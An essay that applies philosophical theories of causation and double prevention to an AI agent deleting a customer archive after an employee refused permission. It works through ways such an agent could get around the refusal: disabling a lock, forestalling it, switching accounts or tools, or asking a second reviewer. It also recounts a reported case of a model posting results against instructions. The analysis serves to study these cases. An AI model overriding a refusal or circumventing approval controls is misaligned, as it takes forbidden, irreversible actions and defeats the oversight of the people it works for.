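# Circumventing a human refusal as double prevention in causal models

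## A refused request and an agent that acts anyway

In double prevention, one event prevents a second event that would have prevented a third. Philosophers of causation are interested in it because the first event can matter a great deal to the third without coming into contact with it. The pattern can also describe a problem with AI agents, which are software systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. The problem arises when an agent asks a person for permission to do something, the person refuses, and the agent brings about the same result by other means. On this description, the agent prevented something that would otherwise have prevented the result.

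Suppose an agent that manages a company's storage asks at 2 pm to delete an archive of customer records. The employee who receives the request refuses, but by 3 pm the agent has deleted the archive anyway. The refusal (R) is the employee's decision not to permit the deletion. The outcome (E) is what the employee meant to prevent, here the deletion of the archive. The barrier (B) is whatever prevents the deletion while permission is missing, such as a lock on the files. The workaround (W) is what the agent does between 2 and 3 pm to delete the archive despite the refusal.

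Such requests are a normal part of how these systems work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes controls under which an AI assistant asks the user for explicit approval before a sensitive action. It also describes a model that, during internal testing, posted its results publicly despite an instruction (not a refusal) to post them only internally. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model and later restored it on a limited basis.

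Two questions arise about the archive. Did the workaround cause the deletion? And did the refusal cause it?

Whether the workaround caused the deletion is hard to settle if the agent only removed a barrier, because philosophers disagree about whether removing an obstacle to something is a way of causing it. One can also ask whether the refusal caused the deletion, though the question sounds perverse because the employee refused in order to save the archive. If the employee had said yes, the agent would have had nothing to work around. The refusal is therefore part of the history of the workaround, which is itself part of the history of the deletion.

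### Actual causes, dependence and prevention

Both questions concern one deletion on one afternoon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) distinguishes claims about particular events, such as that the drought caused the famine, from general claims, such as that drowsy driving causes crashes. Claims of the first kind are claims of actual causation, also known as token or singular causation. General knowledge still helps settle such claims. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2008) takes for granted background facts, such as that lightning can start forest fires, and uses them to work out whether arson caused a particular fire. Still, it could be true both that refusals generally keep archives safe and that this refusal was among the causes of this deletion.

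People tend to name one cause of an event and leave out the rest. They say that lightning caused a forest fire and don't mention the oxygen or the dry wood. In *Two Concepts of Causation*, the philosopher Ned Hall uses an "egalitarian" notion of cause, on which a complete list of the fire's causes must include the oxygen and the wood. The question of whether the refusal caused the deletion needs the same notion. The refusal might be a cause even if no one would think to mention it and the employee did nothing wrong.

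The search for actual causes usually starts with counterfactual dependence. An event E counterfactually depends on an event C if E would not have happened had C not happened. Halpern and Pearl trace the idea to David Hume, who put it forward in 1748. In *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, Hitchcock (2007) uses the name "simple theory" for the view that C is an actual cause of E if and only if E counterfactually depends on C.

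The test applies only to wholly distinct events, so the workaround can't just be the deletion under another description. The reasoning must also run forward in time. Hall adopts a rule under which we change the world at the moment C occurred just enough to remove C, let the laws of nature carry things forward from there, and see whether E still happens. This rule excludes backward inferences, such as concluding that if the archive had survived until 3 pm, the agent must never have asked to delete it.

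On a simple reading, C prevents E if C happens, E does not, and E would have happened without C. Hall treats prevention as the causation of an omission, which is the failure of some event to occur. This raises an old dispute about whether absences can be causes or effects. It seems natural to say that Anna's failure to water her plant caused it to die, but the philosopher David Armstrong held that only what is present helps drive events, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on the metaphysics of causation.

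Hitchcock lists David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer among those who accept prevention and omission as genuine causation, and Helen Beebee among those who do not. Hall and Phil Dowe give them a kind of secondary status. The same dispute applies to double prevention, because the event that would have prevented the outcome never happens.

### The bomber and her escort

The standard illustration of double prevention is a story of Hall's. Suzy is flying a bomber towards an enemy target, and Billy is flying a fighter as her only escort. An enemy pilot, whom Hall calls Enemy, approaches. Billy shoots him down, and Suzy bombs the target. If Billy had not fired, Enemy would have eluded him and shot Suzy down, and the bombing would not have happened. So Billy's shot prevented an attack that would have prevented the bombing.

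When Hall informally asked people whether Billy's shot was a cause of the bombing, their judgments varied quite a lot. Billy seems to deserve part of the credit for the mission's success, and anyone explaining that success would mention him. But in Hall's example, the fight may take place hundreds of miles from Suzy, who knows nothing about it and is unaffected by it. No physical connection then runs from the fight to the bombing, so it can seem just as natural to say that the shot had no causal connection with the bombing at all. Hall himself argues at length that the bombing depends on the shot, although the shot did not help to produce it.

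The dependence is clear whichever side one takes. A formal model lets us calculate it, which becomes useful when a case has more variables than this one.

### Structural equations and interventions

A structural equation is a rule that gives the value of one variable from the values of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces the method with a gas grill. Some variables are simply on or off, with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether someone has connected the gas, pressed the igniter and put meat on the grill. The gas knob, the gas level and the flame run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat runs from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). Three equations describe how the grill works:

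- *Gas level* = *Gas connected* × *Gas knob*
- *Flame* = *Gas level* × *Igniter*
- *Meat cooked* = *Flame* × *Meat on*

The remaining variables get their values from outside the model. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the equations give a gas level of 3, a flame of 3 and well-done meat.

The equals sign in these equations works in one direction. Halpern and Pearl compare it to an assignment statement in a programming language, where the right-hand side determines the left-hand side but not the reverse. The direction matters because the equations are used to work out what would happen under an intervention. An intervention sets a variable to some value, overriding its usual causes and leaving every other mechanism alone. Modelling this means replacing the variable's equation with the new value and solving again.

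For example, someone might pour kerosene into the grill and light it with a match, so that the flame is low regardless of the gas level. This replaces the equation for *Flame* with *Flame* = 1. The meat now comes out rare, since 1 × 1 = 1, but the gas level is still 3. Changes travel only from causes to effects, so the procedure rules out backward reasoning without a separate rule.

Halpern and Pearl model the bomber story with five variables in a chain, each with the value 1 or 0. The variables are *Fires* (Billy pulls the trigger), *Eludes* (Enemy gets away from Billy), *Attacks* (Enemy shoots Suzy down), *Bombs* (Suzy carries out her bombing run) and *Destroyed* (the target is destroyed). Halpern and Pearl leave the equations to the reader, so the table gives them, along with the actual values and the values under two sets of interventions.

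| Variable | Equation | Actual course of events | Billy does not fire | Billy does not fire, and Enemy's guns jam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fires* | 1 (given) | 1 | 0 (set) | 0 (set) |
| *Eludes* | 1 − *Fires* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *Attacks* | *Eludes* | 0 | 1 | 0 (set) |
| *Bombs* | 1 − *Attacks* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *Destroyed* | *Bombs* | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Billy actually fires, so Enemy neither eludes him nor attacks, and Suzy destroys the target. If we instead set *Fires* = 0 and work through the equations in order, Enemy eludes Billy (1 − 0 = 1) and shoots Suzy down, so she makes no bombing run (1 − 1 = 0) and the target survives. The shot and the bombing both occurred, and the bombing counterfactually depends on the shot because it would not have occurred without it. On the simple theory, this makes the shot an actual cause of the bombing.

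The last column shows that if Enemy's guns jam, the bombing goes ahead even if Billy holds his fire. The bombing depends on Billy's shot only because Enemy would otherwise have stopped the bombing.

Substituting each equation into the next gives *Destroyed* = 1 − (1 − *Fires*) = *Fires*. The two subtractions correspond to the two preventions, and they cancel. The bombing therefore depends on the shot in the same way as it would if Billy had fired at the target himself. If there is an important causal difference between shooting a target and shooting down the plane that protects it, this dependence alone does not capture it.

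Halpern and Pearl point out that the model oddly makes Billy's shot a cause of Suzy's bombing run as well, although she had planned the run all along. They trace part of the oddity to the absence of Suzy's plan from the chain, so they add a variable for it. Suzy then bombs only if she plans to and Enemy does not shoot her down: *Bombs* = *Plans* × (1 − *Attacks*). With this change, Billy's shot and Suzy's plan both count as causes of the target's destruction. This seems to fit the egalitarian notion of cause well enough, since getting rid of Enemy would have achieved nothing if no bomber had been on its way.

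### Where the simple test fails

Actual causation cannot be only counterfactual dependence, because an effect may not depend on a cause that has a backup. In a variation that Halpern and Pearl take from Hall, a second escort, Hillary, would have shot Enemy down if Billy had not, and Suzy would still have bombed the target. The bombing therefore no longer depends on Billy's shot. On the simple theory, the shot was not a cause, even though Billy did just what he did in the original story and Hillary did nothing.

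This is a form of preemption, which *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) describes as a case in which a backup process masks an effect's dependence on its actual cause. In Hitchcock's example, which involves no double prevention, an assassin poisons a victim's coffee and the victim dies, but a backup would have poisoned the coffee if the assassin had not. The death does not depend on the assassin's act, yet hardly anyone would conclude that the assassin did not cause it.

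The common remedy is to test for dependence while holding part of the situation fixed. Hillary did not fire, so her variable is held at 0. If Billy's variable is also set to 0, Enemy shoots Suzy down and the bombing doesn't happen. The bombing therefore depends on Billy's shot when Hillary's variable is held fixed, and the shot is a cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition. Formal definitions of actual cause differ mainly over what may be held fixed, and at what values. An agent with a second workaround in reserve would present the same difficulty, because the deletion might not depend on the workaround it actually used.

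The archive case matches the bomber story if the workaround corresponds to Billy's shot, the deletion to the bombing, and the barrier to Enemy. A single agent both deals with the barrier and deletes the archive, whereas Billy and Suzy are two people. That difference may well matter for responsibility, but it doesn't change the equations.

The fit depends much more on whether anything plays Enemy's role. In another of Hall's variations, Enemy's base would have ordered him home, so he was no threat to Suzy and the bombing did not depend on Billy's shot. If the employee's refusal was the only barrier between the agent and the archive at 2 pm, and it would not have stopped the agent, then the agent may not have removed anything that would have prevented the deletion.

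## When a refusal prevents anything

The agent deleted the archive, so nothing prevented its deletion. The claim that the agent prevented a preventer is therefore about what would have happened if the agent had asked at 2 pm, the employee had refused, and no workaround had followed. If the archive would have survived because of the refusal, the refusal would have been a preventer, and the workaround had something to prevent. If it would have survived for some other reason, the double-prevention analysis requires a different preventer. The analysis fails if the archive would not have survived.

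The effect of a refusal depends on the arrangement around it. Under a veto rule, the storage system carries out the agent's deletions after a short wait unless the employee objects. Under an approval rule, the system keeps the archive locked until the employee approves. Under a bare instruction, the agent already has full access to the archive, so the employee's "no" protects it only if the agent complies. The explicit approval that OpenAI describes for sensitive actions is closer to a bare instruction than to an approval rule if only the assistant's own practice of asking holds the action back.

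### Vetoes and withheld approvals

One model covers both the veto rule and the approval rule. The variable *Answer* has three values, for approval, silence and refusal. *Attempt* is 1 if the agent gives the ordinary command to delete the archive, and *Barrier* is 1 if a lock is in place when the agent gives it. Under both rules, *Deleted* = *Attempt* × (1 − *Barrier*). Under a veto rule, the lock is put in place only if the employee refuses, while under an approval rule it stays in place unless the employee approves. The table shows the results when the agent gives the command and tries no workaround.

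| *Answer* | *Barrier*, veto rule | *Deleted*, veto rule | *Barrier*, approval rule | *Deleted*, approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Refuse | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two rules give different results only when the employee stays silent. Under the veto rule, the archive survives only if the employee refuses, so the refusal prevents the deletion whichever alternative we compare it with. Under the approval rule, whether the refusal prevents the deletion depends on the alternative, and "if the employee had not refused" could mean either approving or staying silent. Approval would have allowed the deletion, but silence would have protected the archive just as well as the refusal did, because the lock was already in place before the agent asked.

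Hitchcock's definition of counterfactual dependence supports treating a refusal under the approval rule as prevention. On his definition, one variable depends on another if some alternative value of the second would have changed the first, and approving is such an alternative. But this treats the refusal the same as one under the veto rule, even though under the approval rule an employee who never responded would have had the same effect. Hitchcock grants that variables with more than two values raise a further question about how much dependence a cause needs and of what kind, which he does not fully answer.

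An example in Hitchcock's *Of Humean Bondage* (2003) shows the same ambiguity without any locks. Susan steals a bicycle and the police arrest her. They would not have arrested her if she had bought or borrowed the bicycle, but they would have if she had stolen a pair of skis instead. The claim that her stealing the bicycle caused her arrest seems true with the stress on "stealing" and false with the stress on "bicycle". Hitchcock concludes that there is no absolute fact about whether the theft caused the arrest, only facts relative to a range of alternatives.

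The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer made such alternatives part of the causal relation itself. Others had added a contrast to only the cause or only the effect. The account Schaffer defended in 2005, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, adds both, so that causation relates four things instead of two: c rather than c* causes e rather than e*. Under the approval rule, the employee's refusing rather than approving caused the archive to survive rather than disappear, but the employee's refusing rather than staying silent did not. These claims are compatible because they are about different contrasts.

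The alternative to which the effect is compared also matters. In one of Hitchcock's poisoning stories, an assassin poisons a victim's coffee and a bodyguard adds an antidote too weak to save the victim but strong enough to make the death painless. The antidote caused the victim to die painlessly rather than painfully, but not to die painlessly rather than survive. A refusal that an agent gets around may have a similarly limited effect. If the agent deleted the archive at 3 pm, and approval would have led to its deletion at 2 pm, then refusing rather than approving caused the deletion to happen at 3 pm rather than 2 pm, but did not save the archive.

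An older way to deal with the ambiguity is to say that two events took place where we seem to see one. Hitchcock attributes versions of it to Fred Dretske, David Lewis and Stephen Yablo. In the archive case, the two events would be the employee withholding approval, which would still have occurred if the employee had stayed silent, and the employee saying "no", which would not. On this view, withholding approval prevented the deletion, and saying "no" had no effect on it. Hitchcock objects that this multiplies events needlessly. He adds that the original problem returns if we ask about an event that is essentially the stealing of a bicycle, because we still have to decide whether to imagine Susan getting the bicycle lawfully or stealing something else.

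The contrastive account avoids this, but it needs a contrast, which Schaffer says is set by the context of the causal claim. A manager who asks whether the employee made the right decision is presumably comparing refusal with approval. An engineer who asks whether the system needs anyone to answer requests at all is comparing refusal with silence. Under the approval rule, the refusal matters only to the manager's question, and that seems right.

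Under the approval rule, the lock does the preventing. An agent that gets past the lock has therefore prevented a preventer, even if the employee never saw the request or the agent never made one. A refusal makes the agent's conduct a circumvention of somebody's decision, but it adds nothing to the double prevention.

### Approval as double prevention

Approving a request under the approval rule is itself a case of double prevention. Let *Approves* be 1 if the employee says yes and 0 otherwise. Then *Barrier* = 1 − *Approves*, and substituting this into the equation for the deletion gives:

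*Deleted* = *Attempt* × (1 − (1 − *Approves*)) = *Attempt* × *Approves*

The two subtractions cancel, as they did for the bomber and her escort, and the employee's "yes" removes a lock that would have prevented the deletion. Under the veto rule, there is no lock for approval to remove, so the deletion goes ahead whether the employee approves or says nothing.

Anyone who denies that double prevention is causation would therefore have to say, awkwardly, that an employee who unlocks the archive for the agent does not cause the archive's deletion. They can still hold the employee responsible, but they need a reason other than that the employee caused the deletion.

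An employee who unlocks the archive and an agent that defeats the lock can stand in the same causal relation to the deletion. Double prevention can't be what is wrong with the workaround, because an ordinary approval is also double prevention. The employee had the authority to remove the lock, but the equations don't represent authority.

### When the instruction is the only barrier

When a refusal is only an instruction, with nothing to enforce it, its effect depends on the agent. If the agent deletes the archive unless told not to, then *Deleted* = 1 − *Refuses*, and the refusal prevents the deletion as effectively as a veto enforced by a lock. If the agent will delete the archive whatever the employee says, then *Deleted* = 1, and the refusal makes no difference. The second agent has disobeyed, but whether it has also prevented a preventer is a separate question.

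Complying with an instruction not to delete the archive means not deleting it. This is a problem for the argument that disobeying the instruction is double prevention because it prevents compliance, which would have kept the archive safe. Hitchcock requires separate variables in a causal model to stand for distinct events, and states that exclude each other on logical or conceptual grounds must be values of a single variable. Two assassins who would never both poison the same cup can have a variable each, because only their arrangement keeps both from acting. Complying with the instruction and deleting the archive exclude each other by definition, so they belong to one variable, and the model has no separate barrier between the refusal and the deletion.

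On this view, the disobedience is the deletion under another description. The archive would have survived if the agent had not disobeyed, but only because not disobeying would have meant not deleting it. The disobedience shows that nothing was preventing the deletion.

But compliance can involve more than not deleting something. Suppose the agent reads the refusal, removes the deletion from its task list and starts on other work. At 2:30 pm it reviews its original goal, puts the deletion back on the list and carries it out. The shortened list is distinct from the archive's survival, since someone else could have deleted the archive in the meantime. For half an hour the list kept the agent from deleting the archive, and the review then removed that barrier. This does seem to be double prevention, with the barrier inside the agent.

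So it matters whether, at some time after the refusal, the agent would have left the archive alone if nothing further had happened. If so, something was holding the deletion back, and we can ask what removed it. If the agent took in the refusal and went straight ahead, there was no such time. In the incident that OpenAI reported, if only the instruction could have kept the model's results internal, and the model never began to follow it, then the model removed no barrier by posting them publicly.

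The refusal at 2 pm was a preventer only if this agent would have complied with it that afternoon. Showing that the agent usually obeys would not help, because its record concerns refusals in general. A good record does make it reasonable to rely on bare instructions.

### Refusals that meet no threat

Even a refusal enforced by a lock prevents nothing if the agent was not going to act. Hitchcock describes prevention as "parasitic" because it depends on a threat from elsewhere. An antidote affects whether someone survives only if they have been poisoned. Likewise, a refusal affects whether the archive survives only if the agent would otherwise have deleted it.

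Suppose the agent asks at 2 pm, finds at 2:03 that the company still needs the records, and drops the plan. The employee doesn't know this and vetoes the deletion at 2:05. Philosophers call this structure bogus prevention, after an example that Hitchcock credits to Hiddleston's *Causal powers* (2005). In Hitchcock's telling, an assassin with a lethal poison has a change of heart and puts nothing in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim drinks the coffee and survives.

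With a veto rule, *Deleted* = *Attempt* × (1 − *Refuses*). Here *Attempt* is 0 and *Refuses* is 1. If we set *Refuses* to 0, *Deleted* is 0 × 1 = 0, so the archive survives with or without the veto. On the simple theory, the veto prevented nothing, and most people would probably agree.

Some formal definitions of actual cause imply the opposite. They have to handle cases such as two assassins who each put a full dose of poison in the same cup. The death doesn't depend on either dose alone, but most people think that each assassin caused it. To get this result, the definitions let us suppose that one dose is absent and check whether the death then depends on the other. But we may then also suppose that the assassin who had a change of heart did poison the coffee, in which case the victim's survival depends on the antidote. Likewise, we could suppose that the agent went ahead, and the idle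 veto would count as a cause of the archive's survival.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, show that this problem is not limited to one definition. They compare the antidote with a forest fire that either a lightning strike or an arsonist's match would have been enough to start. The victim survives if the assassin holds back or the bodyguard adds the antidote, and the forest burns if the lightning strikes or the arsonist drops the match. With suitable labels, the two cases have the same equations. But it seems reasonable to call both the lightning and the match causes of the fire, and unreasonable to call the antidote a cause of survival. A definition based only on the equations cannot distinguish the two cases.

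In his earlier paper, Hitchcock separates bogus from genuine prevention by asking which outcomes need explaining. Some states are defaults, which we expect unless something intervenes, and a person's staying alive is normally one of them. In bogus prevention, the victim would survive without the antidote, and because survival is the default, it needs no further cause. Hitchcock thinks we should simply trust the test of dependence in such cases, and the antidote fails it. In genuine prevention, the victim would die without the antidote, and we need the poison to explain the death. The same reasoning applies to the archive if we treat its continued existence as the default, which seems natural enough for stored records, though perhaps less so for temporary files that a system routinely clears.

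Halpern and Hitchcock rank situations by how normal they are, and they test whether something is a cause using only imagined situations at least as normal as the actual one. Showing that the antidote matters means imagining a poisoning with no antidote. Halpern and Hitchcock treat adding poison and adding antidote as both atypical, so the imagined situation and the actual one can't be ranked against each other, and the antidote does not count as a cause. Some readers objected that poisoning drinks is typical of assassins. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that it is still morally wrong, and unusual from the victim's perspective.

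That reply is less convincing for a storage agent, because such agents delete files all the time and there is normally nothing wrong with it. If vetoes are rare and the agent usually follows its requests with a deletion, then an afternoon with a deletion and no veto is more normal than the one that happened. Under the ranking, the veto could then count as a cause of the archive's survival, although the archive was in no danger. Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest a different solution, which they call arguably preferable: add a variable for whether the antidote actually neutralises any poison. In the archive case, the variable would be whether the veto actually stops an attempt. The agent made no attempt, so the veto stopped nothing and does not count as a cause, however common deletions are.

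A veto that prevents nothing at first can also start to matter later. Suppose the agent resumes its plan at 2:40 pm. If the 2:05 veto is still in force, the archive now depends on it, and an agent that gets around it prevents a preventer. If the veto applied only to the request the agent had dropped, a workaround has nothing to remove.

The workaround can be bogus in the same way. If the lock on the archive was already broken, an agent that disables it has prevented nothing. The lock would not have prevented the deletion, so the deletion did not depend on disabling it. The agent may still have believed that it was removing an obstacle, and that may count against it.

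### Refusals with a second safeguard behind them

A refusal may also seem to prevent nothing because something else would have prevented the deletion anyway. Philosophers call this preemptive prevention. In Michael McDermott's 1995 example, as Hitchcock retells it, a fielder catches a cricket ball in front of a wall, and behind the wall is a window. Did the catch prevent the ball from breaking the window?

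McDermott reported that most people say the fielder didn't prevent the ball from hitting the window, because the wall would have stopped it. He also found that an argument could change their minds: if neither the fielder nor the wall had been there, the ball would have hit the window, so between them they prevented it. The ball never reached the wall, so it seems the fielder must have done so.

McDermott's argument does not persuade Hitchcock, who thinks a different prompt would reverse people's judgment. Told that the window was never in danger because of the wall, they would say there was nothing to prevent. He sees no reason to treat the judgment McDermott elicits as correct and the other as a mistake. In his view, we know what would have happened in each case, but "prevent" has no single meaning that settles whether anything was prevented.

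What people say depends on the kind of safeguard. John Collins observed in "Preemptive Prevention" (2000) that we are more willing to credit the catch with protecting the window if a second fielder stands behind the first, less willing if there is a wall, and less willing still if the window is on the moon. Collins and David Lewis concluded that our causal judgments depend on which possibilities we consider too far-fetched. A second fielder could easily drop the ball, but it is harder to imagine a ball getting past a wall, and much harder to imagine one reaching the moon.

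For the archive, a second fielder might be another reviewer, who vetoes any deletion that the employee lets through:

- *Second veto* = *Attempt* × (1 − *First veto*)
- *Deleted* = *Attempt* × (1 − *First veto*) × (1 − *Second veto*)

The agent makes its attempt and the employee vetoes it, so the second reviewer doesn't need to act and *Second veto* is 0. If we set *First veto* to 0, *Second veto* becomes 1 and the archive survives, so whether the archive is deleted doesn't depend on the employee's veto. But if we set *First veto* to 0 and hold *Second veto* at its actual value of 0, *Deleted* becomes 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. By this method, which also worked for the bomber's second escort, the employee gets credit for preventing the deletion.

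If the archive is instead on a disc that physically cannot lose its contents, we could still write an equation in which the disc fails to protect them, but that possibility is hard to take seriously. For cases like this, Hitchcock suggests not including the backup as a variable in the model. The archive then survives whatever the employee does, and the veto prevents nothing.

Most software safeguards lie between these extremes. For instance, a storage system might have a retention rule that rejects any command to delete customer records less than seven years old. The rule looks like McDermott's wall, but how far-fetched its failure is depends partly on the agent. If the agent is good at finding workarounds, the rule could realistically fail, and the employee's veto looks more like a catch with another fielder behind it.

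Two people may also refuse the same request, so that neither refusal is just a backup. Hitchcock considers two bodyguards who each put enough antidote into poisoned coffee to neutralise it. His theory at first implies that neither saved the victim, which he admits may seem counterintuitive. He suggests that the order matters, because the first antidote neutralises the poison and leaves none for the second to act on. If the model includes the state of the coffee after each bodyguard acts, only the first bodyguard counts as having saved the victim. Similarly, the first of two vetoes locks the archive, which is already locked when the second is made.

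Because the agent deleted the archive, any second safeguard must also have failed. Suppose that one workaround defeated both the employee's refusal and a retention rule. If the employee had stayed silent, the retention rule would still have blocked an ordinary delete command, so the refusal made no difference to whether the agent needed a workaround. The workaround still prevented a preventer, because without it the retention rule would have protected the archive.

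## Four ways around a refusal

Suppose the employee's refusal does leave a barrier between the agent and the archive. The agent can take the barrier down (disabling), stop it from going up (forestalling), use a route it does not cover (bypassing), or get another reviewer to approve the deletion. The archive is gone by 3 pm in all four cases, but only some of them involve preventing a preventer.

Let *R*, *W*, *B* and *E* stand for the refusal, the workaround, the barrier and the deletion, each with the value 1 or 0. Assume that the agent gives a delete command as soon as nothing blocks it. In the diagrams, → means "brings about" and ⊣ means "stops".

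### Removing a barrier or keeping it from going up

Hitchcock has an everyday example of disabling. Vandals steal a stop sign, and several hours later there is an accident at the junction that would not have happened if the sign had been there. In the archive case, the refusal puts a lock in place, and the agent responds to the lock by taking it down:

refusal → lock at 2:10 → workaround ⊣ lock at 2:50 ⊣ deletion

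- *B1* = *R*
- *W* = *B1*
- *B2* = *B1* × (1 − *W*)
- *E* = 1 − *B2*

Here *B1* is the lock at 2:10 pm and *B2* is the same lock at 2:50. When the employee refuses, *B1* and *W* are both 1, so *B2* is 1 × 0 = 0 and the deletion goes ahead. If we set *W* to 0, *B2* stays at 1 and the archive survives, so the deletion depends on the workaround.

The lock needs two variables because it prompts the workaround, which then changes the lock. With only one, the equations would be *W* = *B* and *B* = *R* × (1 − *W*), so a refusal would give *B* = 1 − *B*, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a model acyclic if we can order its variables so that none appears on the left of an equation after it has appeared on the right. Splitting the lock into an earlier and a later state makes such an order possible.

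Forestalling happens sooner. If the vandals had taken the sign from a van on its way to the junction, there would never have been a sign there to steal. Under a veto rule, the lock goes on only when the employee's refusal takes effect, and the agent might keep it from taking effect:

refusal → workaround ⊣ lock ⊣ deletion

- *W* = *R*
- *B* = *R* × (1 − *W*)
- *E* = 1 − *B*

This case needs only one variable for the lock, because the agent responds to the refusal and not to the lock. When the employee refuses, *W* is 1, *B* is 0 and *E* is 1. Without the workaround, *B* would be 1 and *E* would be 0. Under an approval rule, the agent doesn't have this option, because the lock was on before it asked for anything.

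Given a refusal, both sets of equations reduce to *E* = 1 − (1 − *W*) = *W*, with the same two subtractions as in the story of the bomber and her escort. *E* depends on *W* in the same way whether or not the barrier was ever up. However, Skow (2023) argues in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention* that whether the interference is causation depends partly on its timing.

### Using another route

An agent that bypasses a refusal leaves the barrier alone. Let *P* be 1 if the agent deletes the archive by the permitted route, which is open only if the employee approves. Let *Q* be 1 if it deletes the archive by some other route, which it takes only if the employee refuses. The workaround is now *Q*:

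refusal ⊣ permitted route

refusal → other route → deletion

- *P* = 1 − *R*
- *Q* = *R*
- *E* = max(*P*, *Q*)

max(*P*, *Q*) is the larger of the two values, so the agent needs only one of the routes. When the employee refuses, *P* is 0, *Q* is 1 and *E* is 1. If we set *Q* to 0, *E* is 0, so the deletion depends on this workaround as it did on the others. But *P* is 0 whatever the value of *Q*, so whatever closed the permitted route still keeps it closed when the archive is deleted.

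An example that Hitchcock takes from Ellery Eells has the same equations. A city's power supply fails, a university's backup generator starts, and the lights in the campus library stay on. Here *R* is the power failure, *P* is light from the city's supply and *Q* is light from the generator. The generator keeps the lights on without repairing the city's supply.

The diagrams for disabling and forestalling have two ⊣ signs between the workaround and the deletion, while those for bypassing have none.

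### Changing accounts or tools

An agent that switches to another account or tool after a refusal is usually bypassing. Suppose the lock restricts only the agent's own account, but the agent can also use a second account that has always had permission to delete the archive. Switching accounts leaves the lock unchanged. Similarly, if the storage system holds back one delete function until the employee approves but leaves a second one open, an agent that uses the second function leaves the hold on the first in place. Someone who inspected the lock the next morning would find it in place and working, and might reasonably conclude that it was the wrong kind of lock to prevent the deletion.

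The exceptions depend on where the barrier is. If the lock is on the archive itself, it blocks every account, and changing accounts helps only if the new account can lift the lock. Lifting it is then disabling, and the change of account is just a step toward that. Similarly, if the second account had no permission to delete the archive until the agent granted it, the agent removed a barrier on the second route, even though it left the one on the first in place.

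A check that rejects requests only from the agent's own account is harder to classify. Whether an agent that uses another account has prevented a rejection seems to depend on what it would otherwise have done. If it already had a request waiting and changed only the account on it, the change prevented a rejection, because the check would have rejected the original request. If it would have sent nothing from its own account, there was no rejection to prevent, and the agent used a different route. Even in the first case, one might object that the check worked correctly and had nothing to react to. The classification is therefore less certain than for a lock that somebody opens.

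### Two readings of "prevents the refusal from preventing"

By 2:30 pm the employee has refused, and the agent cannot prevent that. It might still prevent the refusal from preventing the deletion, a phrase with two readings. The loose reading is only that the refusal would have stopped the deletion if not for the workaround. The strict reading adds that the workaround inhibited the barrier, meaning that the barrier was not in place but would have been without the workaround.

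The table applies both readings to the three structures described so far, assuming a refusal in each case. For bypassing, the barrier is whatever closes the permitted route.

| Workaround | Barrier, with the workaround | Barrier, without it | Deletion, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Forestalling | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bypassing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The loose reading requires only the condition in the last column, which every workaround meets. The strict reading also requires the barrier to change, so bypassing doesn't qualify, because it leaves the barrier as it was.

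The loose reading fits ordinary language. We naturally say that the generator prevented the power failure from putting out the lights. Skow introduces double prevention as A preventing B from preventing C from doing something, and the generator seems to fit that description. The loose reading also captures what the employee probably cares about, that the refusal achieved nothing.

The loose reading counts far too many cases as double prevention. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Billy lets Suzy throw first at a window and will throw his own rock only if she doesn't throw hers. With Suzy's throw as *P* and Billy's as *Q*, the equations are the same as for bypassing. In the encyclopedia's version Suzy throws, but if she decides not to, Billy's rock breaks the window. Her decision would have saved the window if not for his throw, so on the loose reading Billy prevented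 a preventer. Anyone who denies that double prevention is causation would then have to deny that Billy caused the window to break, even though his rock went through it.

A defender of the loose reading could answer that Billy did two things at once. He broke the window in the ordinary way, and by doing so he also kept Suzy's decision from saving it. On this view, those who deny that double prevention is causation deny only that the second description shows him to be a cause. That is consistent, but the second description then adds nothing to the explanation, since we already know from the first why the window broke.

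The double-prevention analysis therefore needs the strict reading. Double prevention is puzzling because it leaves a gap, like the one between the escort's shot and the bombing, and a bypass has no such gap. An agent that deletes the archive from a second account causes the deletion about as directly as software can cause anything. Calling this double prevention would make a clear case of causation look doubtful.

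With *P* and *Q* as defined here, the analysis can't be rescued by treating the closure of every route to the archive as a barrier that the agent removed. "Every route is closed" has the value (1 − *P*) × (1 − *Q*), which always equals 1 − *E*, so this barrier is the same event as the archive's survival. Hitchcock's requirement that separate variables stand for distinct events therefore rules it out. If opening a route and using it are separate steps, there may be a real barrier between them, but then the agent has disabled something.

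A persistent agent complicates both readings. Suppose it takes down the lock, but would have used another route if the lock had held. Then *Q* = *B2* and *E* = max(1 − *B2*, *Q*). If we set *W* to 0, *B2* and *Q* both become 1, and the agent deletes the archive anyway. So the refusal would not have stopped the deletion even without the workaround, although what the agent did to the lock is the same with or without a second route. Holding *Q* at its actual value of 0 restores the dependence, as it did for the bomber's second escort.

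### Asking another reviewer

After the employee refuses, the agent might put the same request to a second reviewer, who approves it. Suppose that the agent does this only after a refusal, that the second reviewer would say yes to any such request, and that one approval is enough to open the lock:

refusal → second request → second approval ⊣ lock ⊣ deletion

- *First* = 1 − *R*
- *Second* = *R*
- *B* = 1 − max(*First*, *Second*)
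- *E* = 1 − *B*

*First* is 1 if the first reviewer approves, and *Second* is 1 if the second reviewer approves. When the employee refuses, *First* is 0 and *Second* is 1, so the lock opens and the agent deletes the archive. If we set *Second* to 0, the lock stays on and the archive survives.

This case combines two of the earlier structures. The expression max(*First*, *Second*) has the form of a bypass, and the agent has gone around the employee's answer, which is still "no" at the end of the afternoon. But the lock was on and protected the archive until the second reviewer's approval removed it. That approval therefore passes the strict test, just as an ordinary approval does under an approval rule.

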